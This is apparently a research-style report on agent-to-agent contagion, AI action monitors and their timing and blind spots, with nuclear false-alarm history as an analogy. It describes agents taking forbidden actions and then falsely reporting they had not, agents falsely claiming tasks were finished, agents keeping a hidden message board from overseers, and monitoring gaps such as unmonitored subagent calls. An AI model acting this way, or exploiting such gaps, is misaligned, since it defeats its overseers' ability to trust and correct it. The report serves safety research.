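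Guardians can lower R by reducing the number of contacts each infected agent makes. Suppose an infected agent contacts one other agent a minute and 20 percent of those contacted adopt its plan. It infects another agent every five minutes on average. If guardians isolate infected agents after an average of two and a half minutes, R is 0.5 and the average outbreak involves two agents. If they take longer than five minutes, R exceeds 1. The same rule produced the 20-minute limit for Code Red.

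R determines whether an outbreak can grow, but the outbreak's speed also depends on the time between one infection and the next. At R = 2, the number of new infections doubles with each generation. A generation takes about ten seconds if agents read and answer each other's messages every ten seconds, and half an hour if they check every half hour. For ALIGN's imagined cascade to reach 50 systems in 30 to 60 seconds, the number of affected systems would have to double every 5 to 11 seconds, about as fast as Slammer. Agents that need several seconds to read a message and write a reply could spread an attack that fast only if each infected several others at a time.

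### Experiments with contagious agents

The experiments of 2026 mostly count steps from agent to agent, not seconds, so they tell more about R than about doubling times.

Wu and colleagues measured how readily an agent continues misbehaviour that another has started. In 20 scenarios, they gave an agent a record of unfinished work that was about to end in a forbidden action, and told it to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the forbidden action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent when they had an ordinary task. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do it than when asked directly. So an agent that would hardly ever start such behaviour may readily continue it. But the researchers wrote the record into the agent's own history, which it has more reason to trust than a message from a stranger, and they did not observe misbehaviour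 spreading between agents by itself.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed spread over many steps. They studied mind viruses, which they define as ideas or goals that make an agent pass them on to other agents. They bred such messages by repeated selection and tested them on chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Infected agents passed the message on in 55 percent of meetings if they had saved it in their standing instructions, and in 17 percent if they had saved it elsewhere. With a success rate of p, a message spreads exponentially if each infected agent meets more than about 1/p others, so at 55 percent, meeting two others is enough.

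But a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers bred new messages to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted but GPT-5.4 did not. Agents with work to do often failed to pass the message on. In a simulated social network, the same breeding methods produced no message that spread successfully by persuasion alone. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

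If guardians could send out such a warning during an outbreak, one detection would protect every agent, as with the content filter in the worm simulations. Papadopoulos and colleagues added the warning in advance, so they did not test how well it would work once an outbreak had begun. They also found that some messages changed as each agent retold them in its own words, and a filter that matches exact text would miss those. Messages that kept their content over many steps tended to be copied nearly word for word, which makes them easier to filter.

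*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a much higher R of 21 to 32, mostly because it assumes that operators clean up only five percent of infected agents in each cycle. At that rate, an agent stays infectious for 20 cycles on average. If operators cleaned up half of the infected agents per cycle, the same infection rate would give an R of roughly 2 to 3. This is still enough for an outbreak, and *AgentWorm* argues that more frequent cleaning cannot contain the attack without isolation.

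The number of agents that read the same channel may matter even more. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses published success rates for planted instructions to calculate when one compromised agent could start an outbreak. Ten readers are enough, even if they all run the frontier model that resisted such instructions best in one benchmark. If each reader had only a one percent chance of adopting the instructions, R would be 0.1 in a channel with ten readers, too low for an outbreak, but 10 in a channel with 1,000.

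In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) takes the mind-virus experiments as evidence that this kind of spread is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that they may also show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really catch on among agents. For example, during the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent justified continuing partly by what its peers were doing, though Anderson thinks such agents may have been inclined to cheat already.

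Anderson also describes a route that needs no contact between agents. If many agents read the same website or work on the same code, something in it may lead them all astray at once. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 trading agents that all read the same fake headline. Each agent sold its entire holding in one order, all within a single decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run. The doubling-time formula does not apply here, because there are no early victims whose behaviour could warn the guardians.

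## What AI monitors detect, and how long they take

Some monitors reach a verdict within milliseconds, the speed at which advocates of an immune system for AI agents expect monitors to detect a change in behaviour. These fast monitors mostly apply fixed rules or answer a single yes-or-no question. Monitors that reason about what they read can take half a minute, and some reviews arrive half an hour after the agent has finished.

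### What a monitor reads

The most direct evidence a monitor can use is the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it edits and the orders it places. Anthropic built such a monitor into "auto mode", a setting of its coding agent Claude Code. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain planted instructions. In tests, restoring this material made the monitor worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without it, however, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

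Messages are weaker evidence. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, gave agents tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether an action was allowed. Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the answer was no, they reported that they had been unable to do it. Among 1,081 violations by agents that had seen the deciding fact, the final report was false in 70 percent of cases with a late request and in 8 percent of the others. Part of that gap comes from one model that often asked late and often lied. In like-for-like comparisons, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the request came late. A monitor that read only the messages would see a careful agent asking first, so it also needs a log that shows when the action ran.

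Many monitors read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts, which can reveal a plan early. A developer with access to the model can also read its internal state, the numbers it computes while it works. Fayyazi and colleagues' monitor takes a weighted sum of these numbers just before the agent writes out its action and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. On new tasks, it flagged 84 to 98 percent of violations, but it also flagged 7 to 14 percent of allowed actions of the same kinds. An agent trying to evade its monitors can make any of these sources less informative.

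### How long a verdict takes

The fastest monitors make the most limited checks. *AgentWall* (2026) describes one that compares each proposed action with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. An even faster one, in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), checks an agent's record in about 7 microseconds but catches only errors in running a tool. In one experiment, it flagged 186 tasks. An agent working without the monitor got 100 of them wrong, fewer than the about 130 expected if the 186 tasks had been picked at random.

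Monitors built on language models take longer, especially if they write more than a verdict. The model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes a single token, meaning allow or block. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 195 tokens per check. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares a model that gives only a verdict with one that adds a reason and, when unsure, a question for the human operator. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a monitor for robots in which several AI agents debate each instruction. Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads about 4,000 tokens and reasons about them before it answers.

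| What the monitor does | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Applies fixed rules | 0.2 milliseconds | *AgentWall* |
| Writes one token | 19–25 milliseconds (median) | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Reads internal state | 32–97 milliseconds | Fayyazi and colleagues |
| Gives a bare verdict | 0.15 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Writes about 195 tokens | 0.6 seconds | *StepGuard* |
| Gives a verdict and a reason | 1.6 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
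| Holds a debate among agents | 9.7 seconds per task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
| Reasons at length | 33 seconds | Fayyazi and colleagues |

The tests used different models, tasks and hardware, so only the large differences mean much.

Whether a monitor's delay matters depends on how fast the agent acts. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed a coding agent over five debugging runs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. Waiting for the 33-second monitor would make that agent more than 20 times slower, but without waiting it would take about 21 more actions before the verdict on the first one arrived. The slow monitor also uses 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, according to Fayyazi and colleagues. An AI monitor can therefore fall behind an AI agent even though both run on the same kind of hardware.

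A quick verdict does not guarantee quick detection. A monitor that reads actions gets no new evidence until the agent acts again, so checking this agent several times a second does not help. If each action carried as little evidence as one look in Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, the monitor would need about 35 actions, or 54 seconds, even if every verdict were instant. Detection within milliseconds is realistic for an action that is plainly wrong on its own, such as sending passwords to an unknown website.

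### Checking before an action runs

Some monitors make the agent wait for approval, so harm can't begin until the monitor has decided. A slow decision delays the agent's work but doesn't give an attacker more time. Nagaraj and Lee count this kind of confirmation step as prevention. It can stop even an irreversible act that comes without warning, provided that the monitor recognises it.

Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which allow edits inside the user's own project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Everything else goes to a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

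Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. By itself, the filter blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

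Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode, the AI monitor, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline is what one would expect if they had stopped reading the requests. Attacks designed to fool the monitor are a harder test. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the monitor.

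OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely, and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3 percent of those caused by planted instructions.

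Simpler checks can help with mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) used fixed rules to catch 95.8 percent of invalid commands before they ran, with false alarms on 10 percent of valid ones. All the false alarms came from one rule, which compares a command's options with the program's help text. The other rules caught half of the errors. But malicious commands are usually valid, so rules like these would let them through.

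Steering an agent away from a forbidden action once may only postpone the violation. When Fayyazi and colleagues' monitor did this with Google's model Gemma-4, violations at that step fell from 41 to 5.5 percent, but 70 percent of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns. Checking every action worked better, reducing violations over the longer run from 68 to 15 percent. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at a single step, so the main advantage of reading the agent's internal state, as their monitor did, was speed.

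### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, and it lets the monitor read a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, used public documents to reconstruct how leading AI developers monitor their own coding agents. Help Net Security's article on the study, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic and delivers its review about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A risk score may arrive after the agent's code is already part of the product. These figures date from around June 2026.

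The 30 minutes start when the interaction ends. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, the review comes three hours and twenty minutes after the act. Even after a very short session, the half-hour wait is slightly longer than criminal groups' average breakout time. The review could still catch an espionage campaign that lasts for weeks.

A monitor that reads a complete record can still misjudge it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of records for cases in which an agent wrongly said it had finished a task. Language models judging the records were poor at spotting these cases. Simple classifiers based on which words appear in a record found four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review, and ran 3,300 times faster. However, the classifiers had learned from labelled examples of this particular failure, and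 no such examples exist for an attack that has not happened yet.

Changing the model can also make a monitor less accurate. The new model behaves differently from its first day, but Help Net Security points out that the monitor keeps comparing it with the old model's behavior until someone updates the rules.

### False alarms among 10,000 agents

Suppose guardians check each of 10,000 agents once a second and raise a false alarm once in a million checks. They would make 864 million checks a day and raise 864 false alarms. If there are ten real attacks a day and the guardians catch nine, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Spending five minutes on each false alarm would take 72 hours of work a day, or nine people working eight hours each.

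A false-alarm rate of one in a million is far lower than the monitors described above achieve. At auto mode's 0.4 percent, 864 million checks a day would produce about 3.5 million false alarms. Real agents would cause fewer, since they pause between actions and fixed rules approve many actions without a check. The guardians could also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. But if the evidence is as weak as in the trading example, the detection-delay formula implies that cutting the rate from 0.4 percent to one in a million would take about 41 more looks, or 41 seconds at one look a second.

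The harm a false alarm does depends on how the monitor responds. Auto mode refuses only the flagged action, tells the agent why and lets it try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. It stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and then calls in a person if one is available. Mild responses like this let guardians act on weaker evidence, which saves time, but they don't work against an agent that needs to be stopped at once.

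### Why more monitors help less than expected

Another way to get more evidence is to add monitors. Nagaraj and Lee show how much this helps when the guardians average their readings:

variance = σ²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Here σ² is the variance of a single monitor's error, N is the number of monitors, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. The value of r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors. Averaging cancels out only the errors that differ from monitor to monitor, so only the second term shrinks as N grows.

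With r = 0.2, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.28σ², as much as about 3.6 independent monitors would (1/0.28). Adding more monitors never reduces it below 0.2σ², the level five independent monitors would reach. In the trading example, one monitor takes 3.5 seconds to detect the attack, and ten independent monitors would take 0.4 seconds. Ten monitors with r = 0.2 take about one second, and adding more never reduces the time below 0.74 seconds.

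The correlation may well be higher than 0.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one sentence follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent if errors had been independent. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent errors. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the correlation may be different for monitors that watch agents. Still, the result gives little support to the assumption that a disguise with a one-in-ten chance of fooling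 one monitor has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling three.

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different model family. This may also make the monitor less likely to side with the agent. But Kohli's nine models came from seven families, so changing developers helps only a little. Giving the monitors different inputs might help more. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, five monitors read the same log, and one forged log fools all five. Monitors that separately read commands, network traffic and the model's internal state would be harder to fool at the same time.

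### Harm that the monitors' data does not show

Extra monitors add nothing if none of them records the relevant fact, as with the deletion counts that don't show what the agent deleted. Nagaraj and Lee also describe harm that becomes visible late because it affects something the guardians measure only indirectly. In their simplest such case, the signal grows with the square of time, so a tenth of the way through the attack it has only a hundredth of its final strength. Checking faster helps little that early because there is almost nothing to detect.

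Existing monitors have gaps of both kinds. OpenAI's reviewer never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. Auto mode doesn't check edits within a project, on the grounds that people can review and undo them later. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code and missed every call to a subagent (an agent given part of another agent's work). A monitor that catches 89 percent of the harmful actions it sees will catch fewer than half overall if half of them happen where it can't see.

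Monitors that read a model's internal state can miss different attacks. The monitor built by Fayyazi and colleagues detects whether the agent treats an action as unauthorised, so it missed a planted instruction signed in the user's name, which the agent took for a real request. After the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks of this type, the monitor cut the success rate of such attacks on Gemma-4 from 11.7 to 5.7 percent.

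### Harm visible only across several agents

A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time can miss an attack divided among several agents, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude. Anderson thinks this is a general weakness, because nearly all current monitoring follows individual agents. He also describes a hidden message board that OpenAI's agents set up during the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. The company had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for those tests, so the episode doesn't show that those systems would have missed the board.

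Delegation can also hide harm. A subagent's instructions come from another agent, but they look like a user's request in the subagent's record, so the task appears fully authorised to a monitor that reads only that record. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another, and reviews the subagent's actions when the result comes back. The first check can stop the handover, while the second only adds a warning to the result.

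That covers pairs of agents that officially work together. Agents that cooperate in secret are harder to find, because the guardians don't know whose records to compare. 10,000 agents form about 50 million possible pairs. If guardians compared every pair once a second, an error rate of one in a million would produce 50 false alarms a second. They would have to narrow the search to agents that share an account, a file or a channel, and might then miss a group that uses an unrecorded channel. They would also have to wait until the agents had completed enough of the separate tasks to show a pattern, and one of those tasks might already have done the damage.

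## Deciding on a warning: the nuclear precedent

After an alarm, somebody has to decide whether to act, possibly before they have time to find out whether it is real. Nuclear planners have studied this problem since the late 1950s. An enemy can target land-based missiles in their silos, so a country that waits for proof of an attack may lose them. Under a policy called launch on warning, the country may fire them on sensor evidence alone, before any enemy warhead lands. This policy has been part of US nuclear strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar policy.

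Waiting usually improves the evidence, because more sensors can detect the missiles. But it also uses up the time left to launch, and when that time runs out, the country has in effect decided to absorb the attack. A leader who would never act on a doubtful warning with an hour to spare might act on the same warning with five minutes left.

### From launch to decision

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen in between. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to three command centres. Warning teams would tell their commanders how confident they were that an attack was under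 way. Increasingly senior officials would then join a conference call, although in a massive surprise attack the commanders would probably add the president immediately. Ground radar could confirm missiles from Russia about ten minutes after launch. The president would hear the options and choose one without needing anyone else's agreement.

The missiles launched in response also need time to escape the attack. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. The president would therefore have to give the order at least that long before the incoming missiles arrived.

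| Event | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites see the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| Radar confirms it | After about 10 minutes | Within minutes |
| Latest moment for the order | After about 23 minutes | After about 8 minutes |
| First warhead lands | After about 30 minutes | After about 15 minutes |

If Russia launched missiles from its territory, there would be 13 minutes between radar confirmation and the deadline, and the conference and briefing would take up part of that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If a submarine launched the missiles, the whole process would have to fit into eight minutes. There could be even less time if the submarine targeted the command system first. In 1981, US defence officials considered a case in which command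 posts and communications were attacked only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. They found no combination of equipment and procedure that was fast enough.

Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, faced this time pressure on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon called to tell him that a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that a radar had actually picked up an old piece of rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

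### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and the screens showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how the pattern gave operators no reason for doubt, because it looked exactly like the all-out attack they had trained for. But within a minute, officers at two other command posts noticed contradictions. They received some data straight from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. The officers settled the matter in less than six minutes, according to a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

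During those minutes, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown's memo contradicts this.

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. A faulty chip was putting the digit 2 into a message that normally reported zero missiles. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at every command post recognised within minutes that the data was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow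 the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

During one of these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from phoning the president when Odom rang again and told him that the other systems had detected nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places the episode in November 1979, and Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, and a chip that inserted twos could easily have produced the number 2,200.

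On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile from the United States and then four more. After about five minutes, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

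On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off the Norwegian coast that resembled a missile from an American submarine. By most accounts, the warning reached Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. Within several minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

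Advance notice is an easy way to prevent such alarms, but governments still use it unevenly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China reportedly gave the United States little warning before testing a submarine missile in July 2026. Operators of AI agents could tell the guardians about planned tests, but an attacker might then try to disguise an attack as a test.

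### What one warning proves

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way at any given moment. A sensor warns of 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false warning 0.1 percent of the time. Ten million moments would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false warnings. So even with a sensor this accurate, a warning means only a 9 percent chance of attack (990 out of about 10,990).

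A second sensor that is equally good and makes unrelated errors would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false warnings, so two warnings together mean a 99 percent chance of attack. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance drops to about one in a thousand. This is why the lack of warnings from satellites and radars was such strong evidence against an attack in 1979 and 1980.

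The second sensor helps much less if the same thing can cause false warnings in both. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false warnings, about 1,000 false warnings remain alongside the 980 real ones, and the chance of an attack is slightly below 50 percent. If it repeats everything the first sensor reports, the chance stays at 9 percent.

US planners tried to make sensor errors independent by using both satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects. Sunlight on clouds may resemble a rocket engine in satellite data, but it gives no radar echo. In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the probability of simultaneous false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive says later analysts were less certain.

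The faults of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers that processed or passed on sensor results. Two independent sensors give little protection if a single computer reports both. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, but data from the other radars went to NORAD and reached the other three posts only through it. An operator who wants independent guardians therefore has to keep their evidence separate until it reaches the decision-maker. Even separate evidence may not be enough when the guardians are language models, which often make the same errors.

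How credible a warning is also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raises that likelihood from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a warning from a single sensor means a 91 percent chance of attack. Officers could then believe a false alarm from a computer fault that they would dismiss when tensions were low. Paul Nitze, a veteran US official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis.

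Real warning systems produced many false indications. In 1969, a White House briefing paper put the rate of false initial reports from one type of radar at 50 percent, and predicted one false alarm a year from a new satellite. Even at that rate, if the yearly chance of a surprise attack were one percent, only about one in a hundred of the satellite's warnings would be real. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or roughly one every four days. The next level of conference, which brought in more senior people, met four times in 1979 and 1980. The highest level, which would have included the president, had never met.

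### The dispute over launch on warning

In 1970, Harold Brown argued that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on US missiles "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An enemy gains little by destroying silos that may be empty when the warheads arrive. On this argument, the ability is useful even if it is never used, as long as the enemy suspects it exists. A directive by President Reagan followed this reasoning. It said the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it also aimed to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do.

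Odom wanted to remove the option from the war plan. He thought the sensors could not reliably show whether an enemy was attacking the missile fields, and he pointed out that the planned counterstrike would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. A study for the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes, but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Submarines at sea also weaken the case for speed, because they can retaliate after the silos are destroyed. Brown's own department described the option as an interim measure that could not replace steps to make the missiles less vulnerable.

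Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that officials learned too little from the false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, they blamed a chip or a wrongly loaded tape when the command system itself had design faults. The outcome might have been worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, supports part of Sagan's argument, attributing the system's shortcomings to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation weakened after planners added a quick launch option in the late 1970s.

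Brown concluded, more reassuringly, that people had noticed the errors quickly and the system had corrected them before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. A Warrior Maven commentator, after decades of nuclear seminars, knows of no alarm in which anyone asked a president to consider using nuclear weapons.

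A Hudson Institute paper quotes Sagan as calling this disagreement "the catch 22 of close calls". Each alarm that ends well can be taken as evidence that the safeguards work or that people were lucky. There were too few serious alarms to settle the question. If each of the four higher-level conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a one-in-five risk of disaster, the chance of all four ending well would still have been 41 percent.

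### Language models and human control

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games but escalated much further in games with a deadline. Real leaders face consequences that a model in a game does not. The models also had no uncertain sensor readings to interpret, so the experiment is better evidence of how a deadline can change a model's choices than of how a model would handle a false alarm.

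Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

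*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither the United States nor China has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, the two countries had already stated the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether they had taken any steps in line with that statement.

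Involving a human may achieve little if that person has only minutes to decide and depends on a machine's summary. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could overrule the display because they could check it against the sensors, but someone who sees only an AI system's conclusion has no way to check it.

### Guardians that can lose by waiting

A guardian that an attacker can disable is in a similar position to a missile in a silo. Suppose that it receives a warning that an agent is about to shut it down, and that it has no time to check. Let p be the chance that the warning is correct, L the loss if the attacker disables the guardian, and C the cost of wrongly halting an innocent agent. Striking first is the better choice when

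p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If losing the guardian is 20 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the guardian should strike whenever the chance of attack is above about 5 percent. A single warning from the sensor described earlier would be enough, since it implies a 9 percent chance. If a backup can take over, losing the guardian may be no worse than a wrongful halt. The threshold then rises to 50 percent, and the guardian should wait for a second source. A guardian instructed to minimise expected harm would make these choices even if it felt no fear.

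When guardians also police each other, one mistake can cause another. Suppose guardian A wrongly concludes that guardian B is compromised and prepares to isolate it. B then detects a real move against it and has reason to act first. After the alarms of 1980, journalists similarly asked whether Soviet officers who saw a US alert might respond with one of their own. A US official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

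The bomber crews' response in June 1980 suggests a way to reduce this pressure. Starting the engines made the aircraft harder to destroy. It was not an attack, and the decision about retaliation could wait. A guardian could similarly copy its records to another machine or hand its work to a backup. The other guardians would have to recognize such a move, or they might mistake it for preparation to attack.

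Another approach is to ensure a response even if the first strike succeeds. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could transmit launch orders if nuclear weapons had exploded and nobody could reach the leadership. In principle, leaders who can count on such a system have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But Perimeter also relied on a few people and a great deal of automation to send launch orders, which worried Blair. US presidents once gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons but gradually withdrew it because, as a retired general told Knight-Boyle, "the risks outweighed the benefits".

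The nuclear comparison is weakest where an action can be undone. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but operators can often pause software and restore it from a saved copy. Around 1960, US analysts made a similar distinction between bombers, which could take off on a warning because they could turn back, and missiles, which were much harder to justify launching on the same evidence. If wrongly pausing an agent does a hundredth as much harm as missing an attack, a guardian should pause it even when the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent. Permanently deleting an agent's work is closer to launching a missile, so it requires stronger evidence.

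Operators of guardians can also rehearse attacks and count false alarms, so they should know their error rates far better than nuclear planners know theirs. But guardians have much less time for each decision. In November 1979, officers needed up to a minute to notice the first contradictions and up to six minutes to reach a conclusion, while ALIGN's design allows 15 to 30 seconds for an entire response. Against a fast attack, guardians may have to pause an agent before checking the evidence, which is reasonable only if a mistaken pause does little harm.

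## Automatic halts: flash crashes and market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges often use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when a price moves too far, before anyone has examined why it moved. The rules don't test whether the move is justified, because a mistaken halt usually stops trading for only a few minutes. Exchanges have had to work this way because trading programs can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening.

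### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock and futures regulators (the SEC and the CFTC) reconstructed this crash in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, the extra volume made the program sell faster.

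| Time (Eastern, p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
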